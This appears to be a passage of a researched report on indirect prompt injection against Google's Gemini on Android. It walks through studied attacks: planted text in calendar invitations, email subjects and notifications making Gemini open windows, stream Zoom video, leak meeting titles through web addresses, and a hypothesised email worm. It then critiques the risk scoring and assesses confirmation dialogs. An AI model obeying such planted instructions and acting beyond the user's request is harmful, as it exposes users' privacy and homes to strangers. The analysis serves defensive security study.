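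He was reviewing a product and didn't try to attack it, so his test doesn't show how Gemini would react to hostile text in one of those apps.

### What the routes imply for injection

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini in early 2025, before AppFunctions arrived with Android 16 and about a year before the Gemini app gained screen automation. Their app attacks are therefore direct evidence only about opening apps and links. The exposure of AppFunctions and screen automation to prompt injection has to be inferred from how they work.

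The permissions for both newer routes depend mainly on which app is calling. This is a sensible protection against a malicious app, which would have neither the permission nor a place on the list. It protects much less against planted text, because Gemini is on the list and would make the call itself, as it did with the shutters.

Normal use of AppFunctions closely resembles a prompt injection attack. In one of Google's own examples, the user asks the assistant to find a noodle recipe in an email from Lisa and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant searches the mail with a function from one app, reads Lisa's email, and calls a function in another app to update the list. Lisa's email is meant to determine what goes on the list. An attacker's email would reach the assistant the same way, and it could also influence which function the assistant calls next.

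A function that does only one specific thing limits the damage a single call can do. For example, planted text can't make a function that adds groceries send a message. But if the assistant can also call a function that sends messages, planted text could get it to call that one instead.

The new consent sessions are vulnerable to planted text that enters the context after the user consents. Suppose the user approves a messaging app for one task, and the assistant then reads a stranger's email in the same session. If the email causes the assistant to call the messaging app again, the earlier consent might cover that call. "Always allow" would make the same risk last longer.

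The label giving the reason for a call may not expose such an attack. If the assistant supplies the label, as the design suggests, a misled orchestrator could mark the call as a user request.

Screen automation also gives attackers more places to put text. An assistant that reads the screen of a delivery app may encounter product descriptions, reviews or messages from a driver, all written by other people. Google warns on the help page that hidden instructions in an app's content could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages. Google says it designed Gemini to stay within the apps and actions relevant to the task, which should limit the targets. But it doesn't promise that its safeguards will stop every attack, and it tells users that monitoring the task is their most important protection.

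The table compares the routes as Google documents them and as Android works in general.

| Route | Reach | How precisely the permitted action is defined | Opportunity for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a web address or app link | Any app that accepts links, and almost any web page through the browser | Varies: the receiving app decides what an address does | Android normally asks nothing; the assistant can ask beforehand and the receiving app afterwards |
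| Calling a function through AppFunctions | Apps that offer functions, with only a limited number connected to Gemini by mid-2026 | Precisely: each function has a stated purpose and set details to fill in | When a session opens, if consent is necessary; "always allow" is the default for apps that haven't adopted user control |
| Screen automation | Selected apps, more than 40 by August 2026 | Loosely: the assistant can tap and type, within limits on apps and tasks | Before a session, when Gemini presents a plan, and before certain steps such as messages and payments |

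## What can an injected prompt do through other apps?

Nassi and colleagues describe six scenarios in which Gemini opens another app, and report running five of them. All five used the simplest of the three routes, a link that the Utilities agent passes to Android. The attacks from the calendar followed the same two-turn pattern as the attack on the shutters.

| Result | Where the planted text was | App that opened | What that app contributed |
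|---|---|---|---|
| A file begins to download | Title of an invitation | Browser | Internet access and a place to save files |
| The attacker learns roughly where the phone is | Title of the same invitation | Browser | Internet access, which reveals the phone's internet address |
| The user's live video reaches the attacker | Title of an invitation, or subject of an email | Zoom | Camera permission and a video connection |
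| Six meeting titles reach an outside server | Titles of two invitations | Browser | A way to send text out |
| The subject of an email reaches an outside server | Subject of another email | Browser | A way to send text out |

### The download and the location

A single invitation produced the first two results. After the user replied, the browser opened a page on the researchers' server, and a download started. The browser's request also gave the server the phone's IP address, which the researchers used to estimate the phone's location.

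Neither result gives an attacker much by itself. Nassi and colleagues report only that the download began, not that the phone installed or ran the file, and a downloaded file usually does nothing until someone opens it. An IP address gives only a rough location. On their scale of privacy harm, the researchers treat this kind of finding as equivalent to knowing someone's neighbourhood or town, and a phone on a mobile network can appear to be somewhere else entirely. A rough location could still be enough for an employer who wants to know whether a sick employee is at home or in another city.

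Every website receives its visitors' IP addresses, so the browser revealed nothing unusual. An attacker normally has to persuade the target to click a link, but here the assistant opened it. The browser needed only internet access, not access to the phone's GPS.

### How a web address carries data out

When a browser requests a page, the server receives the page's address, including any text added to the end. The server can record that text even if no such page exists. Anyone who can choose which address a browser opens can therefore send out a short message in that address.

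The researchers used two invitations to extract the meeting titles. One led Gemini to include a web address in its answer about the day's events, with the titles of those events at the end of the address. The other led Gemini to open that address after the user's next reply. The server then received the titles of six meetings, all of which look like test entries. The address appeared in Gemini's answer, so an attentive user might have noticed it before replying.

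The email attack needed only one message. Its subject line led Gemini to take the subject of another email, from a sender the attacker had specified, and send it out in the same way. Nassi and colleagues call this the exfiltration of a user's emails, but they describe sending only a subject line. A heading on their project website refers more precisely to email subjects. A subject line can reveal sensitive information, such as an illness or a job offer, but the demonstration doesn't show that the attack could extract whole messages.

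These two attacks added a way to get private text out of the chat, which Rehberger's 2023 demonstration lacked. The assistant could put what the calendar and Gmail agents had read into a web address, and the browser would request it, so the agents did not need a tool for sending data to strangers.

A reviewer who checks each agent separately could easily miss this leak. It requires both an agent that reads the calendar and one that opens web pages, and each looks fairly harmless by itself.

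### Video through Zoom

The researchers placed an injected prompt in the title of an invitation, and again in the subject line of an email, and each time got Gemini to open a link to the attacker's Zoom meeting. Zoom then joined the meeting and streamed the user's video.

The user had already given Zoom permission to use the camera, presumably for ordinary calls. That permission still applied when a stranger's text caused the call, because Android checks whether Zoom may use the camera, not who wanted the meeting.

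The result depends heavily on how Zoom behaves when it receives the link. For the attack to work, Zoom must be installed with camera access, and it must join the meeting and turn on the video without waiting for the user. A joining screen with a preview would give the user a chance to back out, and a setting that keeps the camera off at the start of a meeting would prevent the attacker from seeing any video. Nassi and colleagues do not report which settings they used, so their recordings show that the attack worked on their phone, but not how many other phones it would work on.

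Some of the usual protections for video meetings would not help. A waiting room, for example, lets the host decide who comes in, and here the attacker is the host. Apart from the joining screen, the user's best protection is that Zoom appears on the display and is easy to close, but someone who has just spoken to the assistant may have put the phone down and not notice.

The developer of an app like Zoom can do more to intervene than the developer of a browser. A developer who expects people to open the app by tapping links might reasonably treat a tap as a sign that the user wants to proceed. That assumption is unsafe once an assistant can open the same link without a tap, so a confirmation inside the app becomes more valuable.

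After Google's first fixes, SafeBreach got Gemini to open links and start a Zoom stream again, this time through text in message notifications.

### The email worm

The sixth scenario is a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one victim to the next. Nassi and colleagues reason that if planted text can send out an email's subject, it could also send out the addresses of the user's contacts. The attacker's server would then email those contacts the same planted text, and the process would repeat.

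The researchers demonstrated only one part of this, the leak of a subject line. They do not report collecting contacts, sending further emails or reaching a second victim, and say in the paper only that attackers "could" do these things. The abstract of a talk by Nassi and colleagues is worded less carefully and lists launching a worm among the things they show attackers could do.

The Gemini worm would also differ from Morris II, which copied itself, because the attacker's server would write and send the new emails. Shutting down that server would stop the spread. Each new victim would have to use Gemini on an Android phone, ask it about email and continue the conversation. The worm is a plausible extension of the leak, but these conditions could slow it considerably, and nobody has measured by how much.

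### Is this "lateral movement"?

Nassi and colleagues call their app attacks "on-device lateral movement", after the term for an intruder's spread through a network, because the attack leaves the assistant and acts through other apps on the same phone. They contrast this with the "off-device" movement of Morris II. (The abstract of their talk has "inter-device" instead, which would normally mean from one device to another. The demonstrations don't fit that description, since each took place on a single phone.)

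The term is reasonable because an attack that gets from Gemini to Zoom crosses a boundary that the operating system enforces, and it lets the attacker use a camera through Zoom.

An intruder who moves to a second computer usually ends up in control of it. Nassi and colleagues got Zoom to open one link, but they did not take control of the app. They could not read its files or change its settings, and their text never entered a model's context there. Opening a web page in the browser comes somewhat closer to that kind of control, because the page can contain the attacker's own code, though browsers are designed to confine such code to the page.

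"Lateral movement" therefore describes well how the attacker gains permissions, but it overstates the attacker's control over the second app. Android researchers already had a narrower term for one app using another's permissions.

### Permission re-delegation

Felt, Wang and colleagues described the problem in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011). Permission re-delegation happens when an app that has a permission performs a privileged task for an app that lacks it, without involving the user. They treat this as a special case of the confused deputy problem in which the deputy's authority comes from a permission the user granted.

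One study examined 872 Android apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. Of these, 320 (37 percent) had both sensitive permissions and a component that any other app could call, often in the background. This put them at risk but didn't prove that an attacker could exploit them.

The researchers looked for real flaws with a program that traced paths through the core apps' code, from the points where other apps could call in to the operations that Android protects. They then built attacks to test the paths and found 15 flaws in 5 of the 16 core apps, though they think the program probably missed others. The Settings app, for example, switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received an internal message from its own buttons. It accepted the same message from any app, including apps without permission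 to change those settings.

Felt and colleagues also described a hypothetical attack much like the Zoom attack. A user permanently allows a video website to record them, and the site starts to record and stream as soon as it loads. Later the user visits a malicious website, which loads the video site in an invisible frame, and the camera starts without the user's knowledge. In both cases the user did grant the permission, and the video service acts as soon as it opens. However, the website in the example streams to an address the user already knows, whereas the Zoom attacker chooses the meeting.

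#### Where the comparison breaks down

Felt and colleagues distinguish misuse of access, such as one app getting another to use the camera, from data leakage, in which an app passes on private data that it obtained legitimately. They leave leakage to other defences. The Zoom attack is misuse of access. The exposure of meeting titles and an email subject is leakage, because the user had allowed Gemini to read the calendar and the mail. The term "permission re-delegation" therefore covers only some of what Gemini did.

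Their proposed defence, IPC Inspection, shows another difference. (IPC stands for inter-process communication, the messages that running programs send each other.) When a requesting app R sends a message to a deputy D, the operating system reduces D's permissions to those that both apps have. If P(R) and P(D) are the two sets of permissions, then after the message

P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R).

An app without camera access could still open the video app, but the video app could not then use the camera on its behalf. The researchers built this restriction into a version of Android 2.2, where it stopped all the attacks they had found.

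The rule would protect less against a planted calendar title, because Gemini is the app that sends the message to Zoom. If Gemini has camera access, Zoom keeps its own. The rule also doesn't apply to replies. An app that asks another for information keeps its permissions when the reply arrives, because many apps would otherwise stop working. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious reply could exploit this exception, though they did not consider it a common case. It becomes common with an assistant that regularly reads other people's messages, since the planted title is part of the reply to a request for the week's events.

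The remaining difficulty is the launcher, the home-screen app from which people start other apps. Felt and colleagues exempted it from the rule so that apps would not lose permissions when the user opened them. An assistant that opens apps on request does much the same job. Without a similar exemption, a user who asked the assistant to start a video call might find that the camera didn't work. Exempting the assistant would avoid this, but apps it opened because of the planted text would also keep their permissions.

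Apps also remain open to ordinary misuse by other apps. In April, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in EngageSDK, a third-party software library that some Android developers build into their apps. Attackers could exploit it through intents, the messages Android apps use to request actions from each other. Microsoft knew of no attacks, and Android received additional protections against the flaw.

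### The voice assistant as a deputy

Android's built-in assistant was open to misuse long before it had a large language model. Diao, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Your Voice Assistant is Mine*, built a test app called VoicEmployer that had no permissions. It opened Google Voice Search, the assistant at the time, and played a recorded command through the phone's loudspeaker. The microphone picked up the recording and Voice Search carried out the command. If Voice Search asked for confirmation before placing a call, the app played a recorded confirmation too.

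Android lets any app play sound, so VoicEmployer didn't break any rules. Neither Android nor Voice Search could distinguish the user's commands from another app's. Gemini has a similar problem with text.

VoicEmployer could make calls, send texts and emails, and ask about the user's next appointment or current district. To get the answers to the attacker, it first had Voice Search call a number connected to an automatic recorder. Voice Search then spoke the answers aloud during the call. The call carried the data to the attacker, as the web address did in the attacks on Gemini. Diao and colleagues also point out that an attacker could find the user's exact position by repeatedly asking how far away various landmarks were.

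The attack succeeded on all three phone models the researchers tested, from Samsung, Meizu and Motorola. In a quiet room, Voice Search understood nearly every command. Five antivirus apps raised no alarm. The researchers imagined an attack at about three in the morning, when the owner is asleep near the phone. They measured the recording at below 55 decibels from two metres away, and they cite 55 as the level above which noise tends to wake people.

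The screen lock limited the damage, since most commands worked only if the phone had no password or pattern. Calls were an exception because of a flaw in Google's search app. The app was supposed to accept call commands on a locked phone only from a connected Bluetooth headset, but it didn't properly check that one was connected. The researchers reported the flaw to Google in May 2014.

### What the language model changes

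The phone attacks by Felt and colleagues and by Diao and colleagues start with a malicious app that the victim has installed. This gives defenders something to work with. An app store can refuse the app, and the user can delete it. The attacks on Gemini need only text that the assistant will read. The Hacker News (2026) makes this point about SafeBreach's later attacks, which needed no malicious app on the phone, and adds that there is no evidence of anyone using them outside research. (Felt and colleagues' hypothetical attack on the video website didn't need an installed app either, but the victim did have to visit the attacker's page.)

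The attack on the Settings app depended on a programming mistake that exposed a component that should have been private. The attacks through Gemini required no such mistake in Zoom or the browser, because both apps opened ordinary links.

The model also does work that an attacker would once have had to program. Gemini leaked the meeting titles by reading the calendar, selecting the titles, putting them into a web address and opening it. It combined these steps itself after reading two requests in plain English. By contrast, Voice Search had a fixed range of commands, and VoicEmployer had to supply each one at the right moment.

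In return, the attacker gives up some control over timing. VoicEmployer checked the clock, the light sensor and the phone's movement, and attacked only if nobody seemed to be using the phone. A prompt injected through a calendar takes effect only when the user asks about the calendar. The user is then paying attention to the assistant and may well see a browser or a video call open.

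## How serious is the risk?

Nassi and colleagues scored the risk of their fourteen scenarios and concluded that 73 percent of the threats were high to critical. In a statement for the same paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical". The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the scores measure how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do, but not how often anyone tries it.

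### How the scoring works

The researchers used a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for car cybersecurity. In the original procedure (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*), an analyst lists what an attacker could damage and the paths an attack might take, rates the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each path, and combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility, but in one of its examples the analyst adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker would need.

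Nassi and colleagues keep those five factors and add how much the user has to do for the attack to work. They score each factor from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and use the mean as the likelihood. They rate financial, operational, safety and privacy harm separately on a scale from negligible to critical, and use the highest rating as the impact.

The risk is then looked up in a matrix of likelihood and impact. The paper calls this step a multiplication, but the impact levels have no numbers to multiply. Because the factors are scored in whole numbers, each likelihood band corresponds to a range of total points out of 18, shown in the first column.

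| Likelihood (total points) | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (15–18) | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (11–14) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (8–10) | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (4–7) | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (0–3) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

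### The attack on the windows

The researchers scored every attack twice, first against Gemini as they found it and then assuming Google had added a set of defences. The next table shows both scores for the attack that opened the windows.

| Factor | What the attacker needs | Score | What the attacker needs with defences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | 3 | A cluster of GPUs, the processors that run AI models | 1 |
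| Expertise | Degree-level computing skills | 2 | Doctoral-level AI skills | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 | Details of how the guardrails work | 0 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | Several months | 0 |
| User interaction | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 | The same | 2 |
| Total | | 15 | | 7 |

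Without the defences, the likelihood is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

The operational impact is minor, since the user can close the windows again, and the financial impact is negligible. The researchers rate the safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the user at home. The overall impact is the highest of these ratings, critical. Since the attack is also very likely, the risk is critical.

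The privacy rating therefore determines the overall risk level. The safety rating alone would put it one level lower, at very high. The attack moved the apartment's shutters, and people can see in past a raised shutter more easily than they can climb in, so privacy seems the right harm to focus on. "Critical" is a generous rating for it, though. The researchers reserve that level for cases such as stolen passwords or live recording of the user, but after a shutter opens, somebody still has to be outside with a camera to get a picture.

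### Scores for the agent and app attacks

Nassi and colleagues rate all nine agent and app scenarios as very likely without the defences and unlikely with them, so the scenarios differ in risk only because their impacts differ.

| Scenario | Type of invocation | Impact | Risk | Risk with assumed defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Agent | Critical (privacy) | Critical | Medium |
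| Turning on the boiler | Agent | Moderate (safety) | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | Agent | Moderate (safety) | High | Low |
| Starting a file download | App | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | App | Moderate (privacy and safety) | High | Low |
| Streaming video through Zoom | App | Critical (privacy) | Critical | Medium |
| Sending out meeting titles | App | Severe (privacy) | Very high | Medium |
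| Sending out emails | App | Critical (privacy) | Critical | Medium |
| Spreading an email worm | App | Critical (privacy) | Critical | Medium |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The email attack sent out one subject line, which is closer to the meeting titles than to a whole mailbox. If the researchers had rated it severe, as they did the meeting titles, the risk would be very high instead of critical. The worm gets the same score as the Zoom attack, although the researchers recorded the Zoom attack and only argued that the worm was possible.

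Switching someone's lights on or off counts as a high risk because the safety scale treats even a negligible effect on the user's surroundings as moderate harm, and it rates any very likely attack with a moderate impact as high risk. The scale's examples of moderate harm are a boiler turning on and lights going out, and its example of severe harm is an opened window. The researchers evidently wrote the scale with their own attacks in mind, so its results were unlikely to surprise them.

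### Where the 73 percent comes from

The paper doesn't explain its figure of 73 percent. Its text lists four critical risks, two very high and four high, which makes ten of fourteen, or 71 percent.

The paper's summary table suggests that the researchers may have counted one attack twice. It lists the Zoom attack under both Gemini's mobile app and Google Assistant, with one critical score for both. Counting it twice gives eleven high-to-critical threats out of fifteen, or 73 percent. A different count gives the same figure. Without phishing, disinformation and the worm, for which the researchers relied on argument or earlier work, eight of the remaining eleven scenarios are high to critical. The double count is the likelier explanation because the paper applies its figure to all the "analyzed threats", but the other count shows that the figure doesn't depend on attacks the researchers never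 ran.

The same table rates the safety impact of the file download as moderate but its overall impact as minor, even though the overall impact should match the highest individual rating. Following that rule would make the download a high risk and raise the share to eleven of fourteen, or 79 percent. The text doesn't explain either rating, but minor seems more sensible for a file that nobody has opened. The impact of disinformation is negligible in the table but minor in the text. The first rating would make the risk low and the second medium, but the share would be the same either way.

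These discrepancies matter less than the judgements behind the scores. If every attack were only "likely", the same ten would still be rated high or above. If every attack were "moderately likely", the four with a moderate impact would drop to medium, leaving six of fourteen, or 43 percent. Rating the boiler and the lights as minor harms would leave eight, or 57 percent. The headline figure can therefore stay the same despite a fairly large error in likelihood, but it depends more on how seriously one takes the milder harms.

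The percentage also describes only the scenarios the researchers chose to analyse. They were looking for harmful things Gemini could do, and including more pranks would have lowered the figure for the same assistant.

### What "very likely" means

The car standard calls this part of the assessment "attack feasibility", and Nassi and colleagues use the heading "Likelihood/Practicality". "Very likely" here means that an attacker could prepare the attack quickly and cheaply without knowing much, not that a given user will probably be attacked.

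The six factors leave out several things that would affect a real user's risk. The windows attack requires connected windows or shutters, and the Zoom attack requires an Android phone with Zoom installed. Calendar settings can block a stranger's invitation. The score also leaves out how often attempted attacks succeed.

Taking the mean also lets easy requirements make up for an impossible one, even though an attacker usually has to meet them all. Suppose an attack needed equipment that only a few organisations possess, such as the Pegasus spyware, and scored 3 on everything else. The total would be 15, the same as for the windows, and the attack would count as very likely.

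The standard's own example values, listed by Breier and Hou, provide a check on the first score. Unlike that score, they give more points to a harder attack, and preparation time can count for much more than the other factors. The windows attack would get about 3 to 6 points, depending on whether the victim's email address counts as public knowledge. Any attack with up to 13 points is rated highly feasible, so the standard's method also indicates that this attack was easy.

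However, agreement between two versions of TARA is only modest support. Breier and Hou cite car-industry work by Greiner and colleagues, who found that this scoring method gives inconsistent results that often don't match reality. Analysts disagreed especially about what "window of opportunity" means. In Breier and Hou's own analysis, one hardware attack could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker and how much people already knew about the technique.

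Such disagreements are a reason to have several people score the same attack independently. The researchers who devised these attacks also wrote the scales and assigned the scores. They published their criteria, so readers can at least redo the calculation with different judgements.

### The estimate with defences

With the assumed defences, which include checks on what goes into and comes out of each agent, the likelihood of the windows attack becomes

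(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17.

That is just below 1.2, where "unlikely" ends, so the risk falls from critical to medium.

One more point would raise the total to 8 and the mean to 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and the risk would become high. The point could come from any factor except the window of opportunity, which already has the maximum score. For example, an attacker might need less than a month to prepare instead of several. An extra point would raise each of the six medium risks in the second assessment (the five in the table above and phishing) to high. The paper's conclusion that defences could reduce the risk to "Very Low-Medium" therefore depends on a one-point difference in the scores.

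The margin is narrow partly because of the averaging. Five of the seven points come from the window of opportunity and the user interaction, which the defences don't change. On the standard's example values, several months of preparation, an expert, confidential knowledge and specialised equipment would add up to at least 34 points, and 25 is enough for the lowest feasibility rating. If the attacker really did need all those things, the second score would be well clear of the threshold.

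The larger uncertainty is whether the attacker would need them, because Nassi and colleagues assigned these scores without building an assistant with the defences and trying to break it. They also gave all five threat classes the same six scores, although they matched tool misuse with only one of the defences and agent and app invocation with five. Five defences would presumably be harder to beat than one. Gemini's design already included one of the five, keeping each agent's context private, when the attacks succeeded.

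Even if the estimate was right at first, it might not stay right. Breier and Hou point out that the first person to attack a component may need weeks or months, while anyone who follows can use the published procedure. Similarly, an expert might take half a year to find text that gets past an assistant's defences, but copying it would take minutes on a laptop. The score would then be back near 15 until the developer blocked that text.

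SafeBreach's later research, which got past the 2025 fixes, is the nearest thing to a test. In *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, Jungco (2026) reports that the attacker only had to send a specially written message that Gemini might later read from a notification. Sending a message takes neither a GPU cluster nor access to Google's systems. But the defences Google deployed differed from those Nassi and colleagues had assumed, and Yair, who found the way past them, was one of the original study's three authors. The result casts doubt on how much the 2025 fixes reduced the risk, but it doesn't show whether a less experienced attacker could have done the same.

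### Were the attacks "theoretical"?

The short and long versions of Google's statement both contain the word "theoretical". In the long version, which is in the paper's appendix, Google also credits the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack" and says it tested its fixes by rerunning their prompts along with many variations.

The recordings show the techniques working on Google's live products, so "theoretical" is the wrong word for most of them, though it fits the worm and the phishing attack. Google may have meant only that nobody had used the techniques against real users, which the recordings can't disprove.

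On their website, Nassi and colleagues blame a decade of academic work on image recognition for the belief that attacks on AI are impractical. In those studies, an attacker typically made tiny changes to a picture so that a model would misidentify it. This usually required access to the model's inner workings, expensive computers and specialist training, so security professionals reasonably concluded that real criminals would find something easier to do. The researchers argue that this conclusion doesn't apply to assistants, where the attacker writes an invitation in English.

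The researchers have good evidence that an attacker needs neither inside access nor a GPU cluster, since a single recorded attack is enough to show this. They also say they believe that applications built on language models are more susceptible to prompt injection than to traditional exploits of memory errors, which take advantage of the way a program handles the computer's memory. They offer no comparison to support that belief, and fourteen scenarios on one company's assistants couldn't provide one.

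Rehberger, whose earlier work the attacks build on, took a middle position, telling WIRED that the attacks might take a hacker some effort but showed how serious indirect prompt injection could be. Google's own staff have also described the problem in stronger terms than "theoretical". Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

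### Evidence of real attacks

In August 2025, Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that prompt injection attacks in the real world were "exceedingly rare", but he gave no figures.

Google published more detailed evidence in April 2026, after searching Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by intent, and people reviewed the results.

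Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A small number tried to steal data, and others tried to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. These looked mostly like experiments by individual website owners. Google didn't find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. But it found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, and it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

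This is useful evidence about the web, but the attacks on Gemini arrived through calendars and email, which no public archive contains. The search also left out most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording. We therefore can't use it to estimate how many people have received a poisoned invitation.

Later reports come closer to the attacks in the study. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for use against AI agents. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants. Criminals are already using email, one of the routes that Nassi and colleagues used, to send instructions to assistants. However, finding these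 emails doesn't show that an assistant obeyed them or passed control to another agent or app.

For the hand-offs themselves, there is still no public evidence of use outside research, SafeBreach's newer attacks included.

That is some reassurance about organised crime, which tends to leave traces in many inboxes at once, but less about the spouses, employers and former friends whom Nassi and colleagues also considered as possible attackers. Such an attacker might send one invitation to one person, and a victim whose boiler came on unexpectedly would probably assume it was faulty.

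## Does asking the user for confirmation prevent it?

The user whose shutters opened had asked only about meetings. If Gemini had first asked whether to open the windows, the user would almost certainly have said no. User confirmation requires the assistant to get explicit approval before it acts. Because the orchestrator can't reliably identify whose request it is acting on, confirmation leaves the decision to the user, who knows what they want.

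Confirmation also doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A filter has to spot planted text, which attackers can reword, but asking the user about the windows works the same way however the invitation is worded.

Nassi and colleagues recommend that the assistant ask for confirmation before any operation that involves data from an outside source, which they call "control flow integrity". (Later in the paper, the same term refers to a policy that stops the assistant from launching agents after it has read such data, with no option for the user to approve the launch.) Asking for confirmation would have interrupted every hand-off they demonstrated, but also much ordinary use. In Google's example of the noodle recipe in Lisa's email, the assistant would have to ask before adding noodles to a shopping list.

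They also suggest working out what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, and asking the user only if the results differ. The user would get fewer questions but would still be asked about the noodles, because without Lisa's email the assistant would have nothing to add.

### What Google introduced in 2025

In its statement in the appendix to the paper by Nassi and colleagues, Google reported that it had "broadly" introduced confirmation for sensitive operations. Gemini would need explicit approval for potentially risky operations that involved Workspace data (including the calendar and email), interactions between apps (including Zoom and the browser) or control of devices (including the shutters, boiler and lights).

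Google's June 2025 security post, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, is more cautious. It describes a framework that lets Gemini require confirmation for "certain actions", such as deleting a calendar event, which "may" trigger a request. In the post's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, shows their details and asks the user to confirm.

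That confirmation request is a good one because it shows the user exactly what will be deleted. But this user had just asked for the deletion, so the example mainly shows protection against a misunderstanding. In an attack, the request would appear while the user was thinking about something else. Neither document lists the operations that need approval or reports how often users refuse.

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a later design for multi-step tasks. A separate automatic check pauses actions with real-world impact and asks for explicit confirmation, even if the user has chosen "Always allow".

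### When is approval evidence of consent?

Four conditions must hold before a "yes" shows that the user agreed to an action. The user must see or hear the request, and the request must name both the action and its target. The answer must not be able to refer to anything else, and the attacker must not be able to write the request.

"Shall I go ahead?" fails the second condition because the user may think it refers to reading out more appointments, while "Open the living-room windows?" meets it by naming the action. The last condition is the hardest for an assistant to meet because the model that writes the question has the attacker's text in its context.

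Jungco reports that in June 2026 SafeBreach disclosed a flaw in Gemini that let an attacker get approval from users who did not know what they were approving. Google has since fixed the flaw.

The conditions are easier to meet if the operating system shows the confirmation question in a dialog whose wording the model can't change. The table compares such a dialog with a spoken answer.

| Condition | Spoken "yes" in a conversation | System dialog |
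|---|---|---|
| The user perceives the request | The user has to be listening at the time | The dialog can stay on the screen, but the user has to look at it |
| The request names the action and target | This depends on the model's wording | The system can put the details of the actual call into a fixed sentence |
| The answer can refer to nothing else | The model interprets what the user was answering | Each button belongs to one request |
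| The attacker cannot write the request | The model writes it after reading the attacker's text | The sentence is fixed, though a title or name inside it may come from the attacker |

The third condition matters because an assistant that treats a polite reply as the cue to open the shutters could also mistake one for approval. A tap on a system dialog button avoids this mistake because no language model has to interpret it.

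The dialog has weaknesses too. A dialog for deleting a particular event has to show the event's title, which a stranger may have written. The designer can limit the problem by shortening the title and setting it apart visually. The assistant must also be unable to operate the dialog. Otherwise, an assistant that operates apps by tapping could approve its own request, much as the test app VoicEmployer played a recorded confirmation to Google Voice Search in 2014.

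People often talk to an assistant because their hands are busy, and someone cooking or driving won't welcome a confirmation dialog. A designer could accept a spoken answer for controlling the lights but require a tap for opening the windows or starting a video call. That would make the assistant less convenient for only a small part of what people ask it to do.

### What the request has to show

A dialog that names the action may still leave the user unsure what it will do. "Open this Zoom meeting?" is accurate, but the user can't tell from a meeting number that the host is a stranger or that the camera will start. The attack on the meeting titles is harder still to explain in a dialog. Even if "Open this web page?" appeared with the full address, the user would have to notice that the end of the address contains the titles of that day's meetings.

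In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

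One proposal is for approval requests to quote the user's original instructions and show the action as a separate monitor recorded it, not as the agent describes it. The request would also state the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, with links to the evidence. If the details changed after the user approved them, the system would check again.

This design was tested on 80 unpaid volunteers, divided equally among four interfaces. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

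| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

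Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether rearranging that information helped further. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two interfaces was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

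Even with the best interface, people in the study approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although judging requests was their only task. They also refused more of the legitimate ones. At the rates in the table, they would refuse about 142 of every 1,000 legitimate requests with the best interface and 83 with the short description. Half the requests in the study were unsafe. Real users would see a smaller share, so they would probably refuse fewer legitimate requests but also be less alert to an attack.

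Quoting the user's instructions in the confirmation dialog might help more against the calendar attacks than it did here. If the dialog showed the user's question about the week's meetings above a request to open the windows, the mismatch would be obvious without a log.

### Do people read the requests?

People who see many similar requests tend to stop reading them, which is called habituation. Android has long asked users for permission, and the early results were poor. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

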